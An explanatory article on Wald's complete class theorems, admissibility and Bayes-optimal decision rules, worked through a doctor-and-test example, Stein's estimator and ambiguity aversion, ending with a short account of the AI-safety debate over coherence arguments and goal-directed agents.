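# Complete class theorems and the claim that all behavior is Bayes-optimal

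## Decision rules, losses and priors

Complete class theorems are results in statistical decision theory, which studies how to use data to choose actions under uncertainty. They state that, under certain conditions, a way of choosing is optimal given some set of beliefs about the world if no alternative does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. The mathematician Abraham Wald proved the first general versions in the 1940s to help design statistical procedures. Some researchers who work on active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as one kind of statistical inference, now cite the theorems when they describe behavior, and even mental disorder, as optimal given the right beliefs. Critics answer that a description that fits every behavior doesn't explain any of it. The example of a doctor using one medical test is enough to introduce the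 few terms needed to follow this dispute.

### The doctor who treats everyone

A doctor tests patients for an illness. The test is informative but sometimes wrong. The doctor then treats every patient, including those who test negative.

Someone who watched this clinic for a year could explain the habit in two ways. The doctor may think that nearly everyone who comes in is ill, so a negative result is probably an error. Or the doctor may think the illness is fairly uncommon but dread missing a case far more than treating a healthy person. The year's record of results and treatments fits both explanations equally well.

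Something close to this happens in real clinics. Chandler, Jones and colleagues (2008), in *Guidelines and mindlines*, observed 2,082 consultations at two hospitals in Tanzania, where clinicians prescribed malaria drugs to 19% of patients at one hospital and 47% at the other. Only 11% and 5% of the patients who got the drugs, respectively, had tested positive, and the rest had tested negative or had not been tested. The clinicians explained that malaria was common and increasing (the epidemiological evidence pointed the other way), that a laboratory result could be wrong, and that missing a case could kill. One of them expressed both a fear and a belief when discussing a feverish girl with a negative test, asking what one would say if she came back worse in three days and adding that malaria was endemic in the area. Other reasons had to do with what colleagues and patients expected, and those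 fit the doctor's puzzle only if "how bad a mistake is" includes a colleague's disapproval.

Treatment of patients who test negative for malaria varies widely from place to place. *Adherence to national malaria clinical management and testing guidelines* reports that 96% of these patients still received malaria drugs in private clinics in Gambela, Ethiopia. *Factors influencing health workers' compliance with outpatient malaria 'test and treat' guidelines* reports that in Kenya between 2014 and 2016, about 90 to 92% of such patients did not receive them. Kenyan health workers who thought malaria highly endemic in their area withheld the drugs from 89% of patients with negative tests, compared with 95% for workers who thought it less endemic. The area's actual level of malaria made no difference. Belief seems to partly explain the gap between the two groups, though a worker who thinks malaria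 is common may also fear it more. The researchers learned of these beliefs by asking the workers; prescription records alone would not have revealed them.

### The same case in symbols

A *state*, θ, is the unknown fact on which the outcome of an action depends. In the doctor's case, θ is whether the patient is ill or healthy. An *observation*, x, is what the decision maker sees before choosing, here a positive or negative test. An *action*, a, is one of the available options, here treating or not treating. The *loss* L(θ, a) is a number measuring how bad action a is in state θ. Economists mostly use *utility* and computer scientists mostly use *reward*, both of which are loss with the sign reversed. The *likelihood* P(x | θ) is the probability of observation x in state θ.

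In the example, the test is positive with probability 0.8 if the patient is ill and 0.3 if the patient is healthy. The loss is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one.

| State | Probability of a positive test | Probability of a negative test | Loss from treating | Loss from not treating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) calls a loss "simple" if it takes only the values 0 and 1. He recommends it where people find it hard to put exact numbers on their errors, since they then need only sort decisions into right and wrong. In the doctor's case, giving both errors the same loss rules out the fear of a missed case, which was one of the two explanations. Wald knew of this difficulty, and mentions problems in which one type of error leads to deaths and another only loses money. Equal losses serve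 here as a baseline.

A *decision rule* or *policy*, δ, assigns an action to each possible observation, so that a = δ(x). With two test results and two actions, the doctor has four such rules: treat everyone, treat no one, treat only patients who test positive, or treat only patients who test negative. A rule may also choose an action at random, for instance by tossing a coin after each negative result. Wald counts these randomized rules as decision functions too.

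The *risk* of a rule is its expected loss in one given state, averaged over the possible observations:

R(θ, δ) = Σₓ P(x | θ) L(θ, δ(x))

A rule therefore has one risk for each state. The doctor's rule has two, one for ill patients and one for healthy patients, and nothing so far determines how to weigh one against the other.

A prior makes that trade possible. The *prior* π(θ) is the probability of each state before any observation. The *posterior* π(θ | x) is the probability of each state after observation x, and it follows from the prior and the likelihood by Bayes' rule:

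π(θ | x) = P(x | θ) π(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(x | θ′) π(θ′)

If half of the patients are ill, a positive test raises the probability of illness from 0.5 to 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73, and a negative test lowers it to 0.1/0.45, or about 0.22.

A rule is *Bayes-optimal* for the prior π if no other rule has a lower average risk when the prior supplies the weights, that is, if δ minimizes

r(π, δ) = Σ_θ π(θ) R(θ, δ)

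Finding such a rule is easier than the formula suggests. Putting the definition of risk into it and changing the order of the sums gives

r(π, δ) = Σₓ [ Σ_θ π(θ) P(x | θ) L(θ, δ(x)) ]

Each observation now has its own bracket, and the action after a positive test appears only in the bracket for a positive test, so we can minimize each bracket separately. Dividing a bracket by the overall probability of its observation turns the weights into the posterior without changing the ranking of the actions. A Bayes-optimal decision maker therefore computes the posterior from the observation and takes the action with the lowest expected loss under it.

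When both errors carry equal losses, this means acting on the more probable state. If half of the patients are ill, the Bayes-optimal doctor treats after a positive test, when the probability of illness is 0.73, and does not treat after a negative one, when it is 0.22. The doctor who treats everyone is not Bayes-optimal for this prior, likelihood and loss. Treating everyone would be optimal only if at least one of the three were different, and the clinic's records do not show which.

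### Wald's problem and the rules that nothing beats

Wald (1902–1950) worked on geometry in Vienna, left Austria in 1938, the year Germany annexed it, and spent the rest of his career at Columbia University. Statisticians at the time treated estimation and hypothesis testing as separate lines of research, each with its own idea of a "best" method (*Abraham Wald*, International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, 2008). Wald made both of them cases of one problem, that of choosing an action whose loss depends on an unknown state. During the war, a US Navy captain complained that trials of naval shells used far too many rounds (Giocoli, *From Wald to Savage*, 2011), and in April 1943 Wald devised a test that lets the experimenter stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

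Wald wanted to compare rules without assuming a prior, since in many problems nobody knows one. This is possible for some pairs of rules. A rule is *dominated* if another rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In Wald's example, a statistician has nine measurements of an unknown quantity, with normally distributed errors, and must decide whether the quantity is below zero. The statistician could use either the average of the measurements or their median. Close to zero, either answer counts as right, so the two rules tie. Everywhere else, the average has lower risk. The median rule is therefore dominated, and the statistician can reject it without any view on which values are likely.

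A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. This is a weak requirement, because an admissible rule may still do badly in the states that actually occur. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, writes that the advice to avoid dominated choices is almost universally accepted, but that there is no clearly best way to choose among the rest. One way is to choose the rule with the lowest average risk under a prior. A cautious planner might instead choose the rule whose largest risk is smallest (the *minimax* rule), or the rule whose largest shortfall from the best action in each state is smallest (*minimax regret*).

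A *complete class* is a set of rules such that every rule outside it is dominated by one inside it. A statistician who has found such a set can ignore all other rules. Wald credits the idea to the statistician Erich Lehmann. Complete class theorems connect these sets to priors. When there are finitely many states and the losses are finite, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior, according to the summary in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016).

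### Three claims in the same words

Wald did not think the prior in such a theorem had to be anybody's belief. Giocoli quotes a 1950 paper in which Wald describes priors as used "merely as mathematical tools", with no suggestion that a true one exists. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage, a younger statistician who had worked in the same wartime research group at Columbia, instead treated probabilities as a person's own degrees of belief. In his account, an observer can in principle recover these beliefs from the person's choices, and a reasonable person acts on them to maximize expected utility. Savage meant this as a new foundation for statistics, but it had much more success in economics, where the Bayesian decision maker became the standard model of a rational agent.

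After that history the phrase "Bayes-optimal" can carry at least three different claims about people.

On the *prescriptive* reading, people should choose in a Bayes-optimal way. Manski treats Wald's theory as prescriptive, a search for reasonable ways to decide rather than a description of how people do. A survey of how doctors decide could not refute a prescriptive claim. Supporters can argue for it from principles of consistent choice, for example, and critics can point to cases where following it seems foolish.

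The *as-if* reading is only about behavior. The doctor chooses as if Bayes-optimal if the doctor's decision rule coincides with one that is Bayes-optimal for some prior, likelihood and loss, whatever the doctor's thoughts. A poster on the wall might order staff to treat every patient, and a doctor who obeyed it without thinking about probability would satisfy the as-if claim just as well as a doctor who had done the calculations. As Manski stresses, a decision function in Wald's sense is any mapping from data to actions, and it need not involve drawing a conclusion about the state.

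On the *computational* reading, the nervous system represents a prior and a likelihood and combines them into a posterior that guides the choice. The doctor with the poster shows that this claim about mechanism can be false while the as-if claim is true. Even if the computational claim is true, the choices may be poor. A brain might apply Bayes' rule correctly to a badly wrong likelihood, and the person would then choose poorly in the actual clinic while still choosing as if Bayes-optimal for that likelihood. Supporting the computational claim requires evidence beyond a list of choices, such as recordings of neural activity, or experiments that change one ingredient and check whether behavior shifts as the calculation predicts.

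On its own, a complete class theorem supports at most the as-if claim. A proof that treating everyone is Bayes-optimal for a certain prior doesn't show whether the doctor holds that prior, whether the prior is accurate, or whether the patients would be better off with a different doctor.

### Empirical content

The as-if claim is a claim of fact, so we can ask which observations would count against it. The *empirical content* of a theory is the set of possible observations it rules out. The observer is now the researcher studying the doctor, and the observations are the doctor's choices.

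The first theory has no free parameters: half of the patients are ill, the test has the error rates in the table, a wrong action has a loss of 1, and the doctor is Bayes-optimal. Only one of the four rules without randomization is consistent with it, which is to treat only the patients who test positive. If the doctor follows the chosen rule without slips, a single treated patient with a negative test would refute the theory.

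A looser theory holds that the doctor is Bayes-optimal for *some* prior, with the same likelihood and loss as before. It permits every rule that is optimal under at least one prior, so it rules out no more than the strict theory and may rule out less. The same is true each time the theory leaves another component open, whether the loss or the likelihood. If it permits everything a doctor could do, no record of choices can refute it, and a researcher learns nothing about what the doctor does from hearing that the doctor is Bayes-optimal.

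The description might still be useful. A researcher could ask the doctor how common the illness is, as the Kenyan researchers asked about malaria, or could observe the same doctor after a move to a district where it is rare. A fixed loss and a measured prior together yield predictions that can fail. But their content comes from the measurement and the assumed loss, and the bare statement that some prior and some loss exist adds little. How much anyone learns from being told that a behavior is Bayes-optimal for some prior and some loss depends on what the theorems prove, which ingredients a given author holds fixed, and whether anyone can measure them separately.

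## What the complete class theorems prove

The simplest complete class theorem covers problems with finitely many states. It fixes the loss and the likelihood and lets only the prior vary. If losses are finite and the available rules include randomized ones, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Duanmu and Roy also state a partial converse: every rule that is Bayes-optimal for a prior giving each state a positive probability is admissible. In *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) treated the case where the number of possible decisions is also finite.

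Every admissible rule comes with a prior, even though the definition of admissibility doesn't mention one. The prior comes from a geometric argument, which the doctor's four rules illustrate.

### The doctor's rules as points on a graph

Each of the doctor's rules has two risks, so we can plot it as a point. A doctor who follows the test makes a mistake with an ill patient when the test is negative (probability 0.2) and with a healthy patient when it is positive (probability 0.3). That rule is the point (0.2, 0.3).

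If p is the prior probability of illness, the average risk is 0.3 − 0.1p for following the test, 1 − p for treating everyone, p for treating no one, and 0.7 + 0.1p for reversing the test (treating only after a negative result). Following the test is at least as good as treating no one when 0.3 − 0.1p ≤ p, or p ≥ 3/11 (about 0.27), and at least as good as treating everyone when 0.3 − 0.1p ≤ 1 − p, or p ≤ 7/9 (about 0.78).

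| Rule | Risk if ill | Risk if healthy | Priors of illness for which the rule is Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3/11 to 7/9 |
| Treat everyone | 0 | 1 | 7/9 to 1 |
| Treat no one | 1 | 0 | 0 to 3/11 |
| Reverse the test | 0.8 | 0.7 | none |

Following the test beats reversing it by 0.6 for ill patients and by 0.4 for healthy ones. It therefore dominates reversal, and no weighting of the two states can make reversal optimal.

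### Where the prior comes from

Suppose that there are k states. The risks of a rule δ form a list of k numbers, its risk vector:

R(δ) = (R(θ₁, δ), …, R(θₖ, δ))

The *risk set* S contains the risk vectors of all available rules.

Randomization makes this set convex, which means that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If we choose rule δ with probability λ and rule δ′ otherwise, the risk in each state θ is λR(θ, δ) + (1 − λ)R(θ, δ′). As λ goes from 0 to 1, the risk vector moves along the segment from R(δ′) to R(δ). In the doctor's case, the risk set is the parallelogram with the risk vectors of the four rules at its corners.

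Let δ₀ be an admissible rule with risk vector s, and let Q be the set of all vectors that are lower than s in every state. Q is also convex, and it does not intersect S, because a rule with a risk vector in Q would dominate δ₀.

The separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, states that a flat surface fits between any two convex sets that share no point. The surface is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In symbols, there are a number c and a vector w, with at least one entry different from zero, such that

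w · x ≤ c for every x in Q, and w · y ≥ c for every y in S.

The vector w is perpendicular to the surface, and none of its entries is negative. If the entry for some state were negative, we could lower x's entry for that state indefinitely without leaving Q, and w · x would eventually exceed c. Dividing w by the sum of its entries therefore gives k probabilities, which form the prior π.

It remains to check that δ₀ is Bayes-optimal for π. Points in Q come as close to s as we like, so w · s ≤ c. Every available rule δ has w · R(δ) ≥ c. Dividing both by the sum of the entries gives

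Σ_θ π(θ) R(θ, δ₀) ≤ Σ_θ π(θ) R(θ, δ) for every rule δ,

which is the definition of Bayes-optimal.

The other part of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose that δ is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives every state a positive probability, and that some δ′ dominates it. Then δ′ has no higher risk in any state and a lower risk in at least one. Because that state has positive probability, δ′ has a lower average risk than δ, which contradicts the optimality of δ.

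The proof does not involve anyone's beliefs. The prior is the rate at which risk in one state trades against risk in another at the point s. For the doctor who treats everyone who tests positive and tosses a fair coin for the rest, that point is (0.1, 0.65), the midpoint of the parallelogram's edge between following the test and treating everyone. The line along that edge is the only line through the point that keeps the whole risk set on one side, and its normal vector gives a prior of exactly 7/9. Following the test is at a corner, where lines with a range of slopes meet this condition, so a range of priors fits.

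### What a fixed loss and likelihood rule out

With the loss and the error rates fixed, the theorem rules out many of the doctor's possible rules. Two numbers describe a randomized rule: the share of patients treated after a positive test and the share treated after a negative one. If a doctor leaves some positives untreated and treats some negatives, then treating a small fraction ε more of the positives and ε less of the negatives would lower the risk by 0.6ε for ill patients and by 0.4ε for healthy ones. Any such rule is therefore dominated, and the only admissible rules are those that treat all positives or no negatives.

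So in this case, records could refute the claim that the doctor's behavior is Bayes-optimal for some prior. An observer would only need to see both kinds of departure often enough to rule out slips, if they knew the error rates, had settled on equal losses in advance and were sure that the doctor relied only on the test.

The priors that fit a rule may still span a wide range. A doctor who follows the test may think that 30% of patients are ill or that 75% are. For a test that detects a fraction d of ill patients and wrongly flags a fraction f of healthy ones, with d greater than f, following it is Bayes-optimal for priors between

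f / (f + d) and (1 − f) / ((1 − f) + (1 − d)).

With d = 0.99 and f = 0.01, the range runs from 0.01 to 0.99. The better the test, the less an observer can learn about the doctor's prior from seeing the doctor follow it, since doctors with almost any prior should follow a nearly perfect test. The observer can learn much more if the test gives a continuous reading. If the doctor treats above some cut-off and the losses are equal, the probability of illness at the cut-off must be one half. The observer can then use the likelihood to calculate a single prior.

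### Certainty and zero weights

The proof needed only that no rule beats δ₀ in *every* state. Admissibility is stronger, since it requires that no rule does at least as well as δ₀ in every state and better in at least one. Because the proof uses only the weaker condition, the prior it produces may give some states zero weight, and a dominated rule can be Bayes-optimal for such a prior.

Suppose that a better test never misses an ill patient but still flags 30% of healthy ones. Treating everyone has risks (0, 1), and following this test has risks (0, 0.3), so following the test dominates. Yet for a doctor who is certain that every patient is ill, both rules have an average risk of zero. Treating everyone is therefore Bayes-optimal for this doctor, even though it is dominated. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) notes that such cases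 require a tie, because a rule is admissible if it is the only Bayes-optimal rule for some prior.

When there are finitely many states, actions and observations, the risk set has flat sides and finitely many corners. In these problems, a rule is admissible exactly when it is Bayes-optimal for some prior that gives every state positive probability.

For the class to be complete, the risk set must also contain its lower boundary, as it does whenever there are finitely many states, actions and observations. Without this requirement, every admissible rule is still Bayes-optimal for some prior, but a problem might have no admissible rules. Duanmu and Roy give an example with one state, in which an action is any number greater than 0 and at most 1, and the loss equals the number chosen. Halving the number always reduces the loss, so every rule is worse than some other rule.

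### Infinitely many states

In *On Experiments*, Van Rooyen (2025) defends working only with finite sets in computer science, arguing that a digital computer has finitely many states and can represent or approximate whatever else is needed. But much of statistics deals with unknown quantities, such as a length or a speed, that can take any value on a line. In those problems, the link between admissible rules and priors may not hold.

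Take one measurement x of an unknown number θ, with a normally distributed error of variance 1, and let the loss be the squared difference between θ and the estimate. The obvious rule is to report x itself. Its risk is 1 whatever θ is, and it is admissible. Yet it isn't Bayes-optimal for any prior. Under squared error, the Bayes-optimal estimate is the mean of the posterior, and a formula that Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*, traces to the statistician Maurice Tweedie gives this mean as

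x + g′(x) / g(x),

where g(x) is the overall probability density of the measurement under the prior and g′ is its slope. For this to equal x everywhere, g would have to be flat along the entire line. A flat density over an infinite line has an infinite area under it, and a probability density must have an area of 1.

The problem disappears if θ must lie in a bounded range. Suppose we know that θ is between −10 and 10. Reporting x is then no longer admissible, because replacing any estimate above 10 with 10, and any below −10 with −10, does better. Bounded ranges that include their endpoints are the simplest examples of *compact* sets, and most repairs of the theorem start from some form of compactness.

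Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under what the paper calls weak conditions, for any rule that isn't Bayes-optimal, some Bayes-optimal rule does at least as well in every state. The word "essentially" in the title allows for ties, so the Bayes-optimal rule need not be strictly better in any state. Duanmu and Roy consider the conditions in Wald's related theorems quite strong, because they require the risks and losses to be uniformly continuous, and the problem of estimating θ on the whole line doesn't meet them. Restricting the actions alone isn't enough either. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) points out that a compact set of actions doesn't make the set of all rules compact, and that the general theorem leads either to a Bayes-optimal rule or to a limit of such rules.

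Duanmu and Roy prove a cleaner version for compact sets of states. They call a rule *extended admissible* if no other rule beats it by at least some fixed margin in every state. If the set of states is compact (and Hausdorff, a mild condition that keeps distinct points apart) and every rule's risk varies continuously from state to state, the extended admissible rules are exactly the Bayes-optimal ones. Since every admissible rule is also extended admissible, every admissible rule in such problems is Bayes-optimal under an ordinary prior.

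Even then, a prior may leave parts of the rule undetermined. Suppose someone tosses a coin three times and estimates its probability of heads, again with squared error. If they are certain that the coin has either two heads or two tails, they expect three heads or none. Their prior sets the estimates in those two cases at 1 and 0, but it doesn't constrain the estimates after one or two heads, because it gives those results zero probability. They could estimate 0.9 after one head and 0.1 after two and still be Bayes-optimal. But estimating 1/3 and 2/3 instead has lower risk for every coin whose probability of heads is strictly between 0 and 1, and the same risk at 0 and 1.

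Brown (1981), in *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces*, deals with this by building rules in steps. A first prior fixes the actions for the observations it allows. The statistician then sets those observations aside, takes a new prior for the modified problem that remains, and continues until every observation has an action. If the loss is strictly convex, as squared error is, the procedure yields the smallest possible complete class. Skibinsky and Rukhin, in *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map*, show that for any number of coin tosses, an admissible estimate is 0 up to some number of heads, 1 from some higher number on, and given by a Bayes formula in between. Any such formula makes the estimate after two heads out of three at least as high as after one, so the rule of the person who switched them is not admissible.

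### Limits and improper priors

On an unbounded line, one repair is to let the prior grow ever wider. If the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance K, the Bayes-optimal estimate is

K x / (K + 1).

For K = 1 this halves the measurement, and for K = 99 it reduces it by 1%. As K grows without bound, the estimate approaches x, so reporting x is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules. The average risk of the optimal rule, K/(K + 1), also approaches 1, the risk of reporting x.

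A different repair uses an *improper prior*, a set of weights whose total is infinite. One such prior gives equal weight to all intervals of the same length. Applying Bayes' rule to it yields a genuine probability distribution, a normal posterior with mean x, and the estimate is x. But the prior weights aren't probabilities, so a statement such as "θ is probably between −10 and 10" has no meaning before the measurement. Duanmu and Roy mention other problems, including marginalization paradoxes, in which two apparently legitimate ways of using the same improper prior give conflicting answers.

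A rule can be both a limit of Bayes-optimal rules and optimal for an improper prior, and still be dominated. The best-known example comes from the statistician Charles Stein.

### Stein's estimator

Suppose there are p unknown quantities instead of one, each measured once, with independent errors of variance 1. The loss is the sum of the squared estimation errors. The obvious rule is again to report each measurement unchanged, which has a total risk of p. The quantities may be unrelated, so it is hard to see how measuring one could help estimate the others.

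Stein proved in 1956 that for three or more quantities, another rule dominates the obvious one. In 1961 he and Willard James published a simple formula for such a rule:

δ(x) = (1 − (p − 2) / |x|²) x

Here x is the list of measurements and |x|² is the sum of their squares. The rule usually pulls all the estimates toward zero, and pulls harder when |x|² is small. This helps because random errors make |x|² larger, on average by p, than the sum of the squares of the true values.

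Johnstone gives a short proof. For any sufficiently smooth correction γ(x) to the measurements, the risk of reporting x + γ(x) is

p + E[ 2∇·γ(x) + |γ(x)|² ],

where ∇·γ adds up how fast each part of the correction changes with its own measurement. For the James–Stein correction, γ(x) = −(p − 2)x/|x|², the expression in brackets works out to −(p − 2)²/|x|². That is negative for every x, so the total risk is below p whatever the true values are. The gain can be large. With ten quantities that all happen to be zero, the expected total error falls from 10 to 2.

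The statistician Lawrence Brown asked whether this was specific to normal errors and squared loss. According to Johnstone, Brown found the same split between one or two dimensions and three or more across a wide range of error distributions and loss functions. He also connected it to Brownian motion, the random wandering of a particle, which keeps coming back near its starting point in one or two dimensions but can drift away for good in three. This work led to a rule of thumb for choosing priors, which is that proper priors (those whose total is 1) lead to admissible estimates and improper priors that are too spread out lead to inadmissible ones.

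Stein's result also depends on the loss, because whether one rule dominates another depends on how the loss adds up errors in different quantities. The James–Stein rule lowers the total expected error but may make the estimate of a single quantity worse. Brown considered a statistician who can't say how much an error in one quantity matters relative to an error in another. Reporting the measurements is admissible if the relative weights could be anything, because no other rule improves on it under every weighting, but inadmissible if the weights can differ only by a bounded factor.

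### Infinitesimal probabilities

Duanmu and Roy restore the connection between admissibility and priors by enlarging the number system. Nonstandard analysis adds infinitely large numbers and *infinitesimals*, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. A prior can then have an infinitely large variance K and still add up to 1. Under this prior, reporting a single measurement x has an average risk of 1, and the lowest possible is K/(K + 1). The difference, 1/(K + 1), is infinitesimal. Duanmu and Roy prove that, among rules with finite risk, a rule is extended admissible exactly when some nonstandard prior brings its average risk within an infinitesimal of the optimum. The theorem requires no compactness or continuity conditions.

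The rule that Stein showed to be dominated still meets that theorem's condition, because with three quantities, reporting the measurements misses the optimum by 3/(K + 1), which is also infinitesimal. In the later paper with Schrittesser, Duanmu and colleagues show that a rule is admissible exactly when it is optimal among ordinary rules for a prior that gives every state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. Reporting the measurements is not optimal for any such prior, because the James–Stein rule has lower risk in every state.

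The same condition resolves the case of the doctor who was certain that everyone was ill. If the test never misses an ill patient, even an infinitesimal probability that a patient is healthy breaks the tie in favor of following the test. In the finite theorem, a prior guaranteed admissibility if it put positive weight on every state. The 2021 result extends that condition to all decision problems in which every mixture of available rules is also available.

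A prior can be hard to find even when it is known to exist. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) points out that a decision maker can't in general check every prior to determine whether a given rule is admissible. Duanmu and colleagues give the example of the Graybill–Deal estimator, a well-studied way to combine several normal samples that share a mean. Its admissibility was still an open question when they wrote, and they could show only that it is admissible within a certain class of unbiased rules.

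### Why a cautious chooser seems to have a prior

Some people seem to choose without any prior. A minimax doctor, for example, looks only at the worst case. The original test detects 80% of ill patients and flags 30% of healthy ones, so following it has a worst-case risk of 0.3, for healthy patients. The doctor can lower this to 3/11 by treating only 10 out of every 11 patients who test positive, chosen at random, and no one who tests negative. The risk is then the same for ill and healthy patients, and no rule has a better worst case. But this rule is admissible, so the theorem applies to it too. It is Bayes-optimal for a prior probability of illness of 3/11, and someone who saw only the clinic's records could conclude that the doctor believes about 27% of patients are ill.

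*Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics 2017) applies the theorem to economic theories of *ambiguity aversion*, the dislike of bets with unknown odds. Kuzmics argues that a person who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that don't fit expected utility under any prior, but always chooses as if maximizing expected utility under some prior. An earlier version, *Inferring preferences from choices under uncertainty* (Kuzmics 2012), concludes that if people can use dice to choose among their options, an experimenter can test at most whether they use expected utility for lotteries with known odds, whatever the options are.

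Randomization matters because it makes the risk set convex. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a variant of a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 49 white and 51 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, each white or black, in unknown proportions. A person can bet on drawing black from the unknown urn, white from the unknown urn, or white from the known urn. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may take the last bet, which has a 49% chance of winning. No prior supports that choice, because any belief about the unknown urn gives at least one color a chance of 50% or more. Yet neither of the other two bets is better for every possible mix of balls. But if the person tosses a fair coin to decide which color to bet on from the unknown urn, the chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains, so this randomized choice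 dominates the bet on the known urn.

The argument also assumes that people choose a complete plan before they learn anything. Suppose the doctor's clinic receives one of two test kits, each half the time. Both detect 80% of ill patients, but the first wrongly flags 30% of healthy patients and the second 10%. A doctor who waits to see which kit has arrived and then applies minimax will use the rule above for the first kit, with a risk of 3/11 in both states. For the second kit, the doctor will treat everyone who tests positive and 1 in 11 of those who test negative, with a risk of 2/11 in both states. The first rule fits only a prior of 3/11 and the second only a prior of 9/11, so no single prior fits the doctor's behavior across the two kits.

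That behavior is also dominated. Averaged over the kits, its risk is 5/22, or about 0.227, in both states, while following whichever test arrives has a risk of 0.2 in both. A minimax doctor who had to choose instructions for both kits in advance would follow the tests, which is Bayes-optimal for every prior from 3/11 to 7/9. So whether the minimax doctor's behavior fits any prior depends on whether the doctor chooses before or after learning which kit has arrived.

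Greinecker and Kuzmics find this pattern in financial markets. Suppose an asset will be worth either −1 or 1, and a risk-neutral trader can buy or sell up to one unit. A Bayesian trader buys below a single cut-off price and sells above it. An ambiguity-averse trader who thinks the probability of the high value could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and who judges each trade by the least favorable probability in that range, won't trade at any price between −1/2 and 1/2. Economists have used such abstention to explain why many people stay out of the stock market.

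Now suppose the trader places a limit order, which states in advance how much to buy or sell at each price. In the example, prices carry no information about the asset's value. An order that does nothing between −1/2 and 1/2 is dominated by one that buys below 0 and sells above it. If prices are equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1, the extra amounts the second order buys and sells are equal on average. Because it buys at lower prices than it sells, it gains an average of 1/8 more than the first order, whatever the asset is worth. An ambiguity-averse trader who avoids dominated orders will therefore place an order that some Bayesian trader would also place. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove this for much more general markets, including ones with risk-averse traders, and there the dominating order never needs a coin toss.

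Once the price is known, the same trader may want to cancel the order. Someone who maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule wouldn't have this problem, because a plan that was optimal at the start stays optimal as information comes in. Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, show with an example from game theory that the best overall plan can differ from the best choice at each stage for people who update a set of priors and then consider the worst case. Whether an observer can detect ambiguity aversion therefore depends partly on whether people can commit to a plan.

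Whether behavior is Bayes-optimal also depends on what the observer counts as an unknown state. In an appendix, Greinecker and Kuzmics treat the relation between the asset's price and its value as unknown too. Refusing to trade at any price from −1 to 1 then becomes Bayes-optimal for a trader who believes the market always prices the asset at its expected value.

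## When the prior, the likelihood and the loss are all left free

The complete class theorem states that, for a given loss and likelihood, each admissible rule is Bayes-optimal under some prior. In the claim that *any* behavior is Bayes-optimal, the prior, the likelihood and the loss can all vary, and the rule need not be admissible.

Proving the broader claim doesn't require convex sets or separating planes, and most of the proofs take a line or two. Under the original error rates and equal losses, no prior makes it optimal for the doctor to reverse the test and treat only patients who test negative. If the loss or the likelihood can also change, there are several unrelated ways to make the same rule optimal.

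### Losses made to fit

The crudest way to make any behavior Bayes-optimal is to use a constant loss. If every action has a loss of 5 in every state, then every rule has a risk of 5 in every state. No rule dominates another, and every rule is Bayes-optimal for every prior. A doctor with this loss doesn't care what happens to patients, so doing the opposite of what the test indicates is as good as following it.

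A less trivial way to make the doctor's behavior Bayes-optimal is to swap the entries in the loss table, so that treating an ill patient or leaving a healthy one untreated has a loss of 1, and the opposite choices have a loss of 0. If half of the patients are ill, a patient with a negative test is healthy with probability 0.78. The doctor reads the test correctly and treats this patient because the doctor wants healthy patients treated and ill ones left untreated.

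Some rules can't be explained even in this way. Suppose the test can also come out "unclear", which points to illness more than a negative result does and less than a positive one, and that a doctor treats only after an unclear result. Let D(p) be the expected loss from treating minus the expected loss from not treating, when the probability of illness is p:

D(p) = p [L(ill, treat) − L(ill, not treat)] + (1 − p) [L(healthy, treat) − L(healthy, not treat)]

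This is a straight line in p. For the doctor's rule to be optimal, the line must be at or below zero at the middle value of p and at or above zero at the values on either side, which is only possible if it is zero everywhere. So unless the doctor is certain of the patient's state before the test, treating and not treating must be equally bad for ill patients and equally bad for healthy ones. A doctor who is certain needs this tie only in the state they think possible. A free loss that depends only on the state and the action can therefore make every rule optimal, but for some rules only by making the doctor indifferent.

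To explain the rule without indifference, the loss must also depend on the observation:

L(x, a) = 0 if a = δ(x), and 1 otherwise.

The rule δ then has a risk of 0, and any rule that sometimes departs from it does worse. The prior and the likelihood no longer matter. Wald's framework allows such a loss, because the test result can be counted as part of the state. But we have to know what the doctor does before we can write the loss down.

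### Utilities over whole histories

Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, used this construction in a debate about artificial agents. The debate concerned *coherence arguments*, which hold that whatever an agent cares about, it does best by assigning consistent numerical values to those things and maximizing their expected sum. Some people inferred that a highly capable AI system would pursue goals, and that it would be dangerous if its goals differed from ours. Shah objected that the inference skips a step. Take any policy at all, and define a utility over *histories*, that is, over everything the agent has observed and done so far:

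U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy receives a utility of 1 at every step, the most any policy can receive, so it maximizes expected utility whatever the probabilities are. (If some actions can end the process early, the utility also has to stay at 0 after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise, a departure might increase total utility by prolonging the process.) AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Exactly those twitches maximize some utility function, but few people would say the creature is trying to achieve anything.

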